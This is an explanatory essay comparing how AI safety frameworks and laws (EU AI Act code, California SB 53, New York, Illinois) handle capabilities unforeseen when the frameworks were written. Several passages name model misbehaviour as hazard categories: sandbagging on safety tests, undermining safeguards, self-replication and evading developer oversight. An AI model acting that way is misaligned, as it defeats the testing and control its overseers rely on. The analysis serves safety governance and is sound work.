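# Reviewing AI safety plans for capabilities that did not exist when the plans were written

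## What a safety framework covers and who may review it

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer explains how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Frontier developers, such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. They began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California made the practice compulsory for the largest of them with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. In the statute's findings, archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the legislature credited the major developers with establishing the practice but objected that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

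A developer writes its framework before building the models that the framework will govern. A capability is anything a model can do, whether or not anyone has tested for it, and developers often discover one only after training. So a model may have a capability that the framework does not mention. How much that matters depends on how the framework works and on who besides the developer has the authority to judge it inadequate.

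### The parts of a framework

A typical framework centres on if-then rules, which require a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated ability. A hypothetical rule might be that if a model can help a person with one year of university biology make a dangerous virus, the developer will not release the model until it has added filters that block such requests and secured the model's files against theft.

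That sentence reflects several decisions. The first is the choice of hazard, meaning a way in which a capability (or a model's own behaviour) could cause severe harm. Here the hazard is biological weapons. The second is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Here it is enough help for a beginner to succeed. No company will let students try to make a virus, so the developer needs an indirect test of whether a model has reached that level. It might ask two groups of students to plan the work on paper, one with the model and one without, and treat the threshold as reached if the group with the model does far better. Someone must then decide whether the filters are good enough. Any of these decisions can be wrong. For example, a paper exercise may be a poor guide to laboratory work, and a filter that stops beginners may not stop a determined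 chemist.

Safety frameworks also cover much of the administration around such rules. SB 53 requires a framework from "large frontier developers", which are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Four concern the rules themselves: how the developer sets thresholds and tests for them, which mitigations it applies, how it reviews their adequacy before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. Four concern the running of the company: the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the response to safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The other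 two are how the developer takes account of national and international standards and what would lead it to revise the framework.

Revision is the topic that bears most directly on unforeseen capabilities, and the statute lets the developer decide nearly all of what the framework says about it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Between reviews, each new model requires a transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage by one of the routes it names. The summary only has to cover assessments carried out under the framework, so a capability the framework doesn't test for has no obvious place in the report.

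### Three ways to outrun a framework

A safety framework can fail to cover a new capability in three ways. The capability may exceed the highest level the framework covers, lead to a known hazard by a route the framework does not include, or create a hazard the framework does not list. These failures look different to people inside the company, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Overshoot happens when a model's capability in a listed hazard (one that a law or framework names in advance) exceeds what the authors expected. Suppose the highest cyber threshold in a framework describes a model that helps a skilled attacker work faster, and the matching safeguard is to watch customer accounts for suspicious use. The next model breaks into well-defended networks with no human help. The rule still applies, and the test may well detect the jump, but the safeguard was designed for a weaker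 model and the framework has no higher tier.

With a new route, the harm was foreseen, but the model causes it in a way that the tests do not measure. In the invented virus rule, the student exercise measures advice. A model might give mediocre advice but be able to operate automated laboratory equipment over the internet, so that its user need not understand anything. Students with the model would plan no better on paper than students without it, so the developer would conclude that the model is below the threshold and release it without the filters.

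Hazards that a framework doesn't list are harder to picture. In one possible case, copies of a single model manage the savings of millions of people, and each copy lawfully follows its owner's instructions. Because the copies reason alike, they all withdraw money from the same banks within the same hour. A framework that covers only weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control would have no rule about this, and therefore no threshold or test for it.

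The borders between these cases depend partly on wording. The model that runs a laboratory is a new route to a listed hazard if the framework lists "biological weapons", but an unlisted hazard if the framework lists only "advice to beginners on making viruses". A list with broad entries will therefore look more complete than a list with narrow ones, even if the two developers run the same tests. Anyone who wants to know how well a framework would handle unexpected capabilities has to read the tests themselves.

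### Adequacy and adherence

A safety framework's adequacy is easy to confuse with the developer's adherence to it. The framework is adequate if following it would keep risk acceptable, and the developer adheres to it by doing what it says.

Suppose the developer with the student exercise runs it on every model, on schedule, with an outside observer present. It publishes the scores and releases without filters only the models that fall below the threshold. The developer has adhered to its framework perfectly, but if one of those models can run a laboratory, the framework was inadequate all along. An auditor who checks each promise against the company's files will find nothing wrong. A company could also have an excellent framework that nobody there consults once the release date is near.

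An auditor with access to a company's records and a list of its promises can check whether the company adheres to its safety framework. Assessing whether the framework is adequate requires judgement about models that may not exist yet, which is one reason legislators have found adherence easier to regulate. But if a company can be fined only for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a strong reason to advise making few promises and wording them loosely.

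### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm specific to the most capable of these models. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice carry out their duty under a written framework, which includes a procedure for identifying risks. They send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

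The obligations started to apply in August 2025, but, as Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the AI Office could do little about a framework it disliked. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective or risk-mitigation measures. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

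According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, wherever it is headquartered.

A developer does not need the Office's approval of its framework before it releases a model, but the Office can judge whether the framework is adequate. The law requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a developer that has faithfully followed a weak framework may have failed in that duty. The Office can also test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's choice of tests. For the laboratory-running model, this power to test matters more than the fine.

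Recent amendments to the Act have not changed these powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027. Those rules concern particular uses of AI, such as in hiring, and the AI Office continues to oversee general-purpose models directly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reached the same view of the delay while the package was still under negotiation, but treated understaffing as the bigger problem. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Judging whether a framework is adequate takes far more expert time than checking that a company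 has filed one, so a staff shortage would probably affect those judgments first.

### California

California deliberately took a different approach. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill. Its successor, SB 53, relies on transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. It also records that, to meet opposition, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped both independent audits from 2030 onwards and a power for the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. That power would not have let the Attorney General set standards for a framework.

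The statute gives no Californian authority the power to reject a framework as inadequate. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and, normally every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It may make regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for California's. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. AGORA's text lists four grounds for suing: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, failing to report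 an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework.

An Attorney General who thought a framework was dangerously weak would have to bring the complaint under one of those grounds. A framework that skipped one of the ten topics would arguably not comply, but one that covered all ten badly probably would, since the duty is to describe how the developer "approaches" each. A developer that called its safeguards sufficient while knowing they were not could face a claim for a misleading statement, although the statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The most promising argument relies on the developer's own commitments. If the framework says that the company will deploy a model only when its mitigations are adequate, then deploying with plainly inadequate ones breaks the framework, and the Attorney General can challenge their adequacy as a failure to follow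 it. A developer can prevent this argument by drafting the framework carefully.

Employees are another source of information for the Attorney General. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The Attorney General may well learn from these reports that a framework is failing, but the statute provides no remedy for that failure itself.

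### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet changed the position. Its final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including the ten topics, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The larger difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the Act "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that California's law gives its agency no similarly broad authority. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It is unclear whether it could also prescribe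 what a sufficient framework contains, and the Act does not mention a power to reject one.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact people, and contains nothing about safety.

Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, though neither the audit nor the framework duty begins until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and gives the auditor access to unredacted material. But the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied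 and whether its internal controls work. These are again tests of adherence, so the auditor in the student-exercise example could sign a clean report.

There were several federal proposals in 2026, but none had become law by early December. One was the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, under the draft, licensed private auditors would assess every six months whether a developer's risk mitigation was adequate to address catastrophic risks. They could also have to file a supplemental report when unexpected model capabilities cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding. No state law addresses unforeseen capabilities so directly. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically, which would most affect SB 53 and its counterparts in New York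 and Illinois. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it. The federal executive has told its agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. It has also set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release, but neither step gives anyone the power to reject a framework.

Two later proposals would let the government act directly against a developer or a model. The bill described in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce when catastrophic risk is imminent. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for developers and a government power to block the release of certain unsafe models,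 subject to challenge in federal court. They had published no text and were still discussing the extent of the power. Such a power would let an official stop the laboratory-running model without first proving anything about the developer's framework, provided that somebody had noticed what the model could do. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, has said they concern catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which California's statute already names.

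## The case for a fixed list of hazards

California's statute and most developers' frameworks deal with severe risk by naming a few hazards in advance. A general rule would be harder to follow and enforce, though a fixed list may seem a strange way to prepare for surprises. If a law told developers only to keep their models from causing severe harm, a conscientious developer would not know which tests to run or which results should worry it, and a reluctant one could always claim to have considered the matter carefully. If the law names biological weapons, the developer can ask virologists which steps beginners fail at, build a test around those steps, and fix in advance the score at which it will add safeguards. An outsider can then ask for the test, the score and the date on which the safeguards were added. The student exercise in the invented virus rule is crude, but people who disagree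 about much else in AI could agree on whether the company had run it.

A short list also conserves scarce expertise. Few people know enough about both pathogens and language models to design a good test, and the EU's AI Office may not have enough staff even for its present work. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, defends narrow frameworks partly for this reason. Sorting risks by severity lets a company put most of its effort where the harm could be greatest, while ordinary policies cover the rest.

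The best evidence that a fixed list can catch a capability that did not exist when the list was written comes from Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026. The upper threshold for hacking in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), called Critical, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and it kept many of the model's training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).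 *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI's first.

So a sentence from April 2025 changed what OpenAI did sixteen months later, at real expense. It was less useful for deciding what to do next. The framework specified no safeguards for Critical models and required the company to halt development until it had some. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, had already pointed out this gap. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 the update was still only planned, and the company was working out its security requirements while Astra was on hold.

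### How a hazard gets onto a list

OpenAI's main list has three hazards, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews and approves the account of how each could lead to severe harm. A hazard must meet five criteria to join the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025, stating that it did not fit the criteria. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, so the last column below is a reconstruction.

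| Criterion | What it requires | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm | A beginner follows a model's advice and makes a known pathogen | A model's messages swing an election or provoke violence |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential for that harm | Tests cover five stages, from the first idea to release | Experiments can detect changed opinions, which are a long way from severe harm |
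| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An epidemic could do this | Hard to show |
| Net new | Existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of actor | Beginners could not do this with a search engine | Propaganda is old, though cheap personal propaganda may not be |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it | Nobody can recall a virus | Usually slow, and opponents can reply |

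Biological weapons pass easily, and the category shows how much a good entry can contain. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it gives meaningful help that lets a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI had therefore thought of the laboratory-running model in the earlier example. Its tests also examine whether a model can use tools, for instance to order materials online.

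Persuasion probably does not meet the severity criterion. OpenAI explained why it removed persuasion by citing its definition of severe harm, and added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The definition is based on casualties and financial damage. Most people would call a stolen election a catastrophe, but it need not kill anyone or destroy any property, so it can fall below the threshold however persuasive the model is. Better tests would not settle this part of the decision, because it is a judgement about which harms matter.

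The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar set of features for choosing risk domains. The model should add to the danger beyond what existing tools provide, and the harm should be severe, large in scale, and fast or potentially irreversible, with a credible path to it. A path can be credible even if it is unlikely, although the Forum warns developers against becoming too speculative. The Forum finds a consensus emerging on three domains. Weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks have precedents, but the third domain, advanced autonomous behaviour, covers models that pursue goals of their own or rapidly improve themselves. The Forum concedes that there are no established ways to assess this third domain, but it still belongs on the list because the Forum does not ask that a hazard be measurable.

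In the first version of its framework, Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, declined to follow other developers in setting thresholds for nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. It argued that studies of whether such capabilities would arise and cause harm often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen, or a developed method for testing it. Studies of biological risk, for example, looked at access to information but not at the other steps needed for an attack, and did not systematically compare models with the internet. Cohere therefore limited its assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as insecure code and discriminatory summaries of job applications.

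This was a fair complaint about the evidence in February 2025, but it has a serious flaw as a policy for later models, because the observable risks change faster than a company revises its framework. Autonomous hacking of well-defended systems was speculative then, and within nineteen months OpenAI had a model that could do it. Cohere's release rule would not have helped either, because the company considers a model ready when its tests find no significant regression from earlier versions, and a model could gain a dangerous ability without getting worse at anything.

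### California's definition, part by part

California's statute includes its list of hazards in the definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces. The statute requires a framework to cover a risk only if the risk meets every part of that definition.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute defines neither word. Courts often take "foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, so a company could not excuse itself simply by failing to imagine the risk. The standard still works poorly for unexpected capabilities, because a developer that tests widely and finds one can hardly call the resulting risk unforeseeable, while a developer that never looked could at least argue that it was.

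The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of it, must also materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars, or the tens of billions that the Forum mentions. However, the harm must arise from a single incident, so a model that gave millions of people slightly bad medical advice could kill thousands of them over a year without meeting the threshold.

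The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

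The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The model that runs a laboratory is probably covered, although "assistance" does not clearly describe a model that does all the work. The copies that withdraw millions of people's savings in the same hour are not covered, because each withdrawal is lawful, even though the losses could pass $1 billion within hours. Manipulation of voters is not covered either.

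The most surprising omission is cyberattacks directed by people. If a gang uses a model to attack a chain of hospitals and a gang member directs each step, the attack has meaningful human supervision, so it falls outside the cyberattack route even though it is just as harmful. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove the bottlenecks in large-scale hacking, whoever is in charge. Developers may list more hazards than California requires, and they have good reason to include these attacks.

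### How lists change

Developers often revise their lists, adding some categories and removing others. OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion, which the company now handles through rules on how its models behave, limits on political uses of its products and investigations of misuse. It also split an older category, model autonomy. Self-improvement became its own Tracked Category. Other parts, including a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, moved to a second list called Research Categories, for hazards that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons also moved to that list.

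Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a hazard similar to the one OpenAI had dropped. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. It labels this level "exploratory", with a caveat that the level may change substantially.

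OpenAI (2026) has since covered manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with California's statute and the EU's code of practice. The framework's four categories are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's definition does not cover manipulation, so OpenAI must have included it because of the EU's code. OpenAI thus has two lists. It describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, but names the newer document as its framework under California's law. The Attorney General therefore probably could not enforce, as part of that framework, a promise that appears only in the older document, such as the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

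The older list will change again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels to its framework without adding any new domains. These levels sit below the critical ones and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. One applies to models that help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a weapons attack. The other applies to models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Models at either level get a lighter version of the treatment for critical ones. This should help with overshoot, since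 a company that responds at a lower level has more time before the next, but it does not address hazards outside the existing four domains. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

California's list of hazards is much harder to change. The Department of Technology's yearly advice to the legislature, first due by 1 January 2027, must take account of technological developments and the scientific literature. But the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official entry for this duty, names only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". All three determine which models and companies the law covers. The definition of "catastrophic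 risk" is not included. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the purpose is to keep the law aimed at models and developers at the frontier.

The department will therefore have to report each year on whether 10^26 operations is still the right amount of computation, but not on whether the three routes are still the right ones. A legislator can propose a fourth, but the statute makes nobody responsible for noticing that California needs one. This stability has some merit. A company cannot quietly drop biological weapons from the statute as OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list, and every large developer can plan around a definition that only a new law can change.

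### Hazards that nobody can measure yet

OpenAI's second criterion, that a hazard be measurable, is the most troubling one for anyone worried about unforeseen capabilities. Somebody has to understand a hazard fairly well before they can build a test for it, so a list that admits only measurable hazards will tend to leave out the newest. OpenAI's Research Categories show this. Besides autonomous replication, they include sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests than it does in real use, and the undermining of safeguards. These could let a model defeat the rest of the framework. Nuclear weapons are in the same categories even though they are not new, because OpenAI says it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. A well-known hazard can therefore also fail the criterion if the people who write the list are not allowed to run the experiments.

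The argument for the criterion is that it makes commitments enforceable. If no test can detect a threshold, nobody can show that a model has crossed it, and a developer can promise strict safeguards above that threshold without being held to them. OpenAI's newer framework, for example, sets out three tiers of ability for cyber offence, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. For manipulation, it states only that the approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. The EU's code got the hazard included, but the entry contains very little that an official could show OpenAI had breached.

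This is a good argument about thresholds but a weaker one about what belongs on the list, partly because measurability is less fixed than it sounds. The science of manipulation was just as young for Google DeepMind, which still wrote down a critical level, however vague. OpenAI called most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and published them anyway. Whether a hazard has a threshold depends to some extent on how much the company wants one, and under OpenAI's criteria, the company that would have to build the test also decides whether anyone can build it.

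A safety plan can also attach duties to a hazard without setting a threshold for it. For each research hazard, OpenAI commits to developing an account of how it could cause harm, working on ways to measure it and publishing summaries where feasible. Long-range autonomy carries a more concrete duty. It has no threshold of its own, but because of it OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) whenever a model reaches High in any Tracked Category. A regulator could check whether that report exists and read it, even without an agreed test for autonomy. It makes sense to set thresholds only for hazards that can be measured, but a plan shouldn't leave a hazard out because it can't be measured. OpenAI comes close to accepting this with its second list, though most of the duties attached to that list are so loose that a company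 could meet them with very little work.

A hazard that nobody has thought of won't be on any list, so rules based on listed hazards can wrongly clear a dangerous model. Google DeepMind's framework treats a model that reaches none of the tracked or critical capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning holds only if the list is complete. The company says it continues to assess whether other domains belong on the list, but the framework sets no minimum for how much of this assessment it must do.

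## The case for a duty to look for new hazards

The most direct remedy for an incomplete list is a duty to identify, meaning an obligation to search for unlisted hazards. The EU's code of practice (the Code) imposes this duty on developers who sign it. They must consider four specified systemic risks, and must also look for others before they put a new model on the market.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the Code's safety rules and was drafted by independent experts, bases the duty on precaution. Its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and on that basis state that developers should consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. A developer that waits for good data on a hazard may not get it until the hazard has hurt someone.

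Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reach a similar view by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They build on a framework by Campos and colleagues (2025) that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. Those industries learned much of what they know from accidents. AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because some of the possible harms are global or irreversible and capabilities can improve before adequate safeguards exist. The rest of a safety framework also depends on the search for new hazards, since a developer cannot set a threshold or prepare a safeguard for a hazard it has not identified.

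California's "foreseeable" standard may give an advantage to a developer that never looked for new hazards. A duty to search also removes that advantage, because failing to look is itself a breach. It makes sense to place this duty on the developer, which has the model months before anyone else and can test it with the safeguards removed.

### How the Code's search works

Measure 2.1 of the Code has a closed part and an open part. The closed part requires every signatory, whatever it thinks of its own model, to treat four risks as identified: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

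In the open part, the developer first lists risks that could come from the model under five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including economic security, public mental health, concentration of power and animal welfare. The developer must also consider research and forecasts, incidents and near misses, what it has learned from monitoring released models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

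Next, the developer examines the nature and sources of each candidate. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources and states that there may be more. Fourteen are capabilities, such as controlling physical systems. Ten are propensities (tendencies in a model's behaviour), such as colluding with other AI systems. The other 13 concern the model's setting, such as how many people use it and which tools it can access.

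Finally, the developer decides which candidates count as systemic. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model. Six other characteristics, including speed and irreversibility, also count toward classifying a risk as systemic.

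The Code makes developers search widely for risks, but it lets them discard much of what they find. For example, a team following the Code would have a fair chance of anticipating the bank run in which a model's copies all withdraw their owners' savings in the same hour, because the Code lists "economic security" among its examples and interactions with other AI systems among its sources of risk. The developer might still exclude this risk at the last step. If copies of an older, weaker model would behave the same way, the danger comes from how many people share an adviser and not from the most advanced capabilities, so the developer could argue that it is not systemic.

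For each remaining risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must set measurable capability tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for a risk found through the open search if tiers are unsuitable. A new hazard can therefore enter the process before anyone has built a test for it, which OpenAI's criteria for Tracked Categories do not allow. However, OpenAI's decision to set no tiers for manipulation looks doubtful, because manipulation is one of the four specified risks.

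### Open-ended testing starts too late

Measure 3.2 requires developers to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, which means examining a model for unexpected behaviour without a fixed set of questions or hazards. The requirement applies at the analysis stage, which the developer carries out for each risk it has already identified, and the stated purpose of the testing is to understand that risk better. Testers working on cyber offence, for example, must have some freedom to explore, but only within topics related to cyber offence. No measure requires anyone to explore the model without a particular hazard in mind, although open-ended testing seems well suited to finding unknown hazards.

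The identification stage can rely mostly on documents. The developer must consider relevant information about the model, including anything odd its testers happen to have noticed, but it need not run new tests to gather more.

Suppose a model has learned to use ordinary shopping records to predict who will soon become seriously ill, far more accurately than any doctor. Insurers and employers would pay for these predictions, and millions of people could lose insurance or work. Nobody testing for weapons, hacking, manipulation or loss of control has a reason to show the model shopping records. The team listing candidate hazards has probably never read about this ability, because no earlier model had it. The developer would most likely learn of it from a customer after release.

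The Code can take account of chance discoveries. If a tester working on cyber offence happens to find the shopping ability, the developer should have to return to the identification stage under the Code's rules on reassessment. But the Code does not require a deliberate search of the model itself at the start. Requiring some open-ended testing before the developer compiles its list would narrow this gap, and the extra cost should be modest because developers already employ people for this kind of testing.

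### The cryptography example under two laws

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

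VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could if they spent enough computing power on it. He also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Outsiders have little information for judging the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, notes that the statement names no algorithm. It also quotes two US government notices from 2 December that are hard to reconcile. One calls the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while the other found no immediate and widespread threat.

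This ability had been shown publicly in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They had also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. By December the companies were deliberately testing for cryptographic ability, so this is more a new route to a familiar hazard than an unforeseen one.

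A developer applying the Code would start with the specified risks. One of these, cyber offence, covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example through automated discovery of vulnerabilities. The wording fits software flaws best, but a weakness in a cipher is also a vulnerability, and under the recitals, signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. The developer would therefore probably have to treat automated discovery of cipher weaknesses as an identified risk, even without an open search for new risks.

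The open search matters more for secretly reading encrypted messages. Someone who has recorded such messages for years and can now read them arguably hasn't attacked anything, but the Code includes privacy and public security among its types and examples of risk. The risk also seems specific to the most advanced models, and its effect on the EU market could be enormous. It is less clear that the impact can spread through businesses that build on a model if that model is unreleased and has no customers.

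The result of the analysis would depend heavily on which attacker the developer imagines. The Code requires testers to match the efforts of the attackers in the relevant scenario. A developer that imagines a criminal gang will test with a gang's computing budget and may find nothing. It would have to spend far more if it imagined a hostile state. Interpreting the results also takes expertise. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running the code. A subtler speedup, such as the AES result, is harder to check because experts often have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing, even when a computer has verified the proof.

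California's definition of catastrophic risk uses different criteria, mainly whether a person supervises the attack and whether one incident causes enough deaths, injuries or property damage. The table applies both sets of rules to four invented cases.

| Case | Does the Code's procedure reach it? | Does California's definition reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone exploits a broken cipher to steal $2 billion from banks in one attack | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes |
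| A gang directs a model at each step of the same theft | Yes, as cyber offence | No, because people supervise the model |
| A foreign state uses a model to find the weakness, then reads years of recorded medical and diplomatic messages | Probably, as cyber offence or through the open search | Probably not, because there are no deaths and little property damage to count |
| Thieves steal a developer's notes on the weakness and use them without any AI | Unclear, because the danger now comes from the notes and no longer from the model | Probably not, because the model does not carry out the attack |

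The Code covers more of these cases, but a regulator might hear about them later. A signatory must give the AI Office a full report on a model only when the model goes on the market. Before that, the Office may get no more than a high-level description of how the company expects its next models to differ. A signatory that found a cryptographic weakness in an unreleased model in the summer could therefore have kept the details from the Office until launch. Even then, it could redact whatever its own country's national security laws required. California could hear first, through its quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, if the risk fits its narrower definition.

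This example supports broad entries on a list more than an open search. Three of the four cases fall under cyber offence, or probably do, and a statute could copy that entry without requiring anyone to search. An open search would add much only in the case of secretly reading old messages.

### What developers promise in their frameworks

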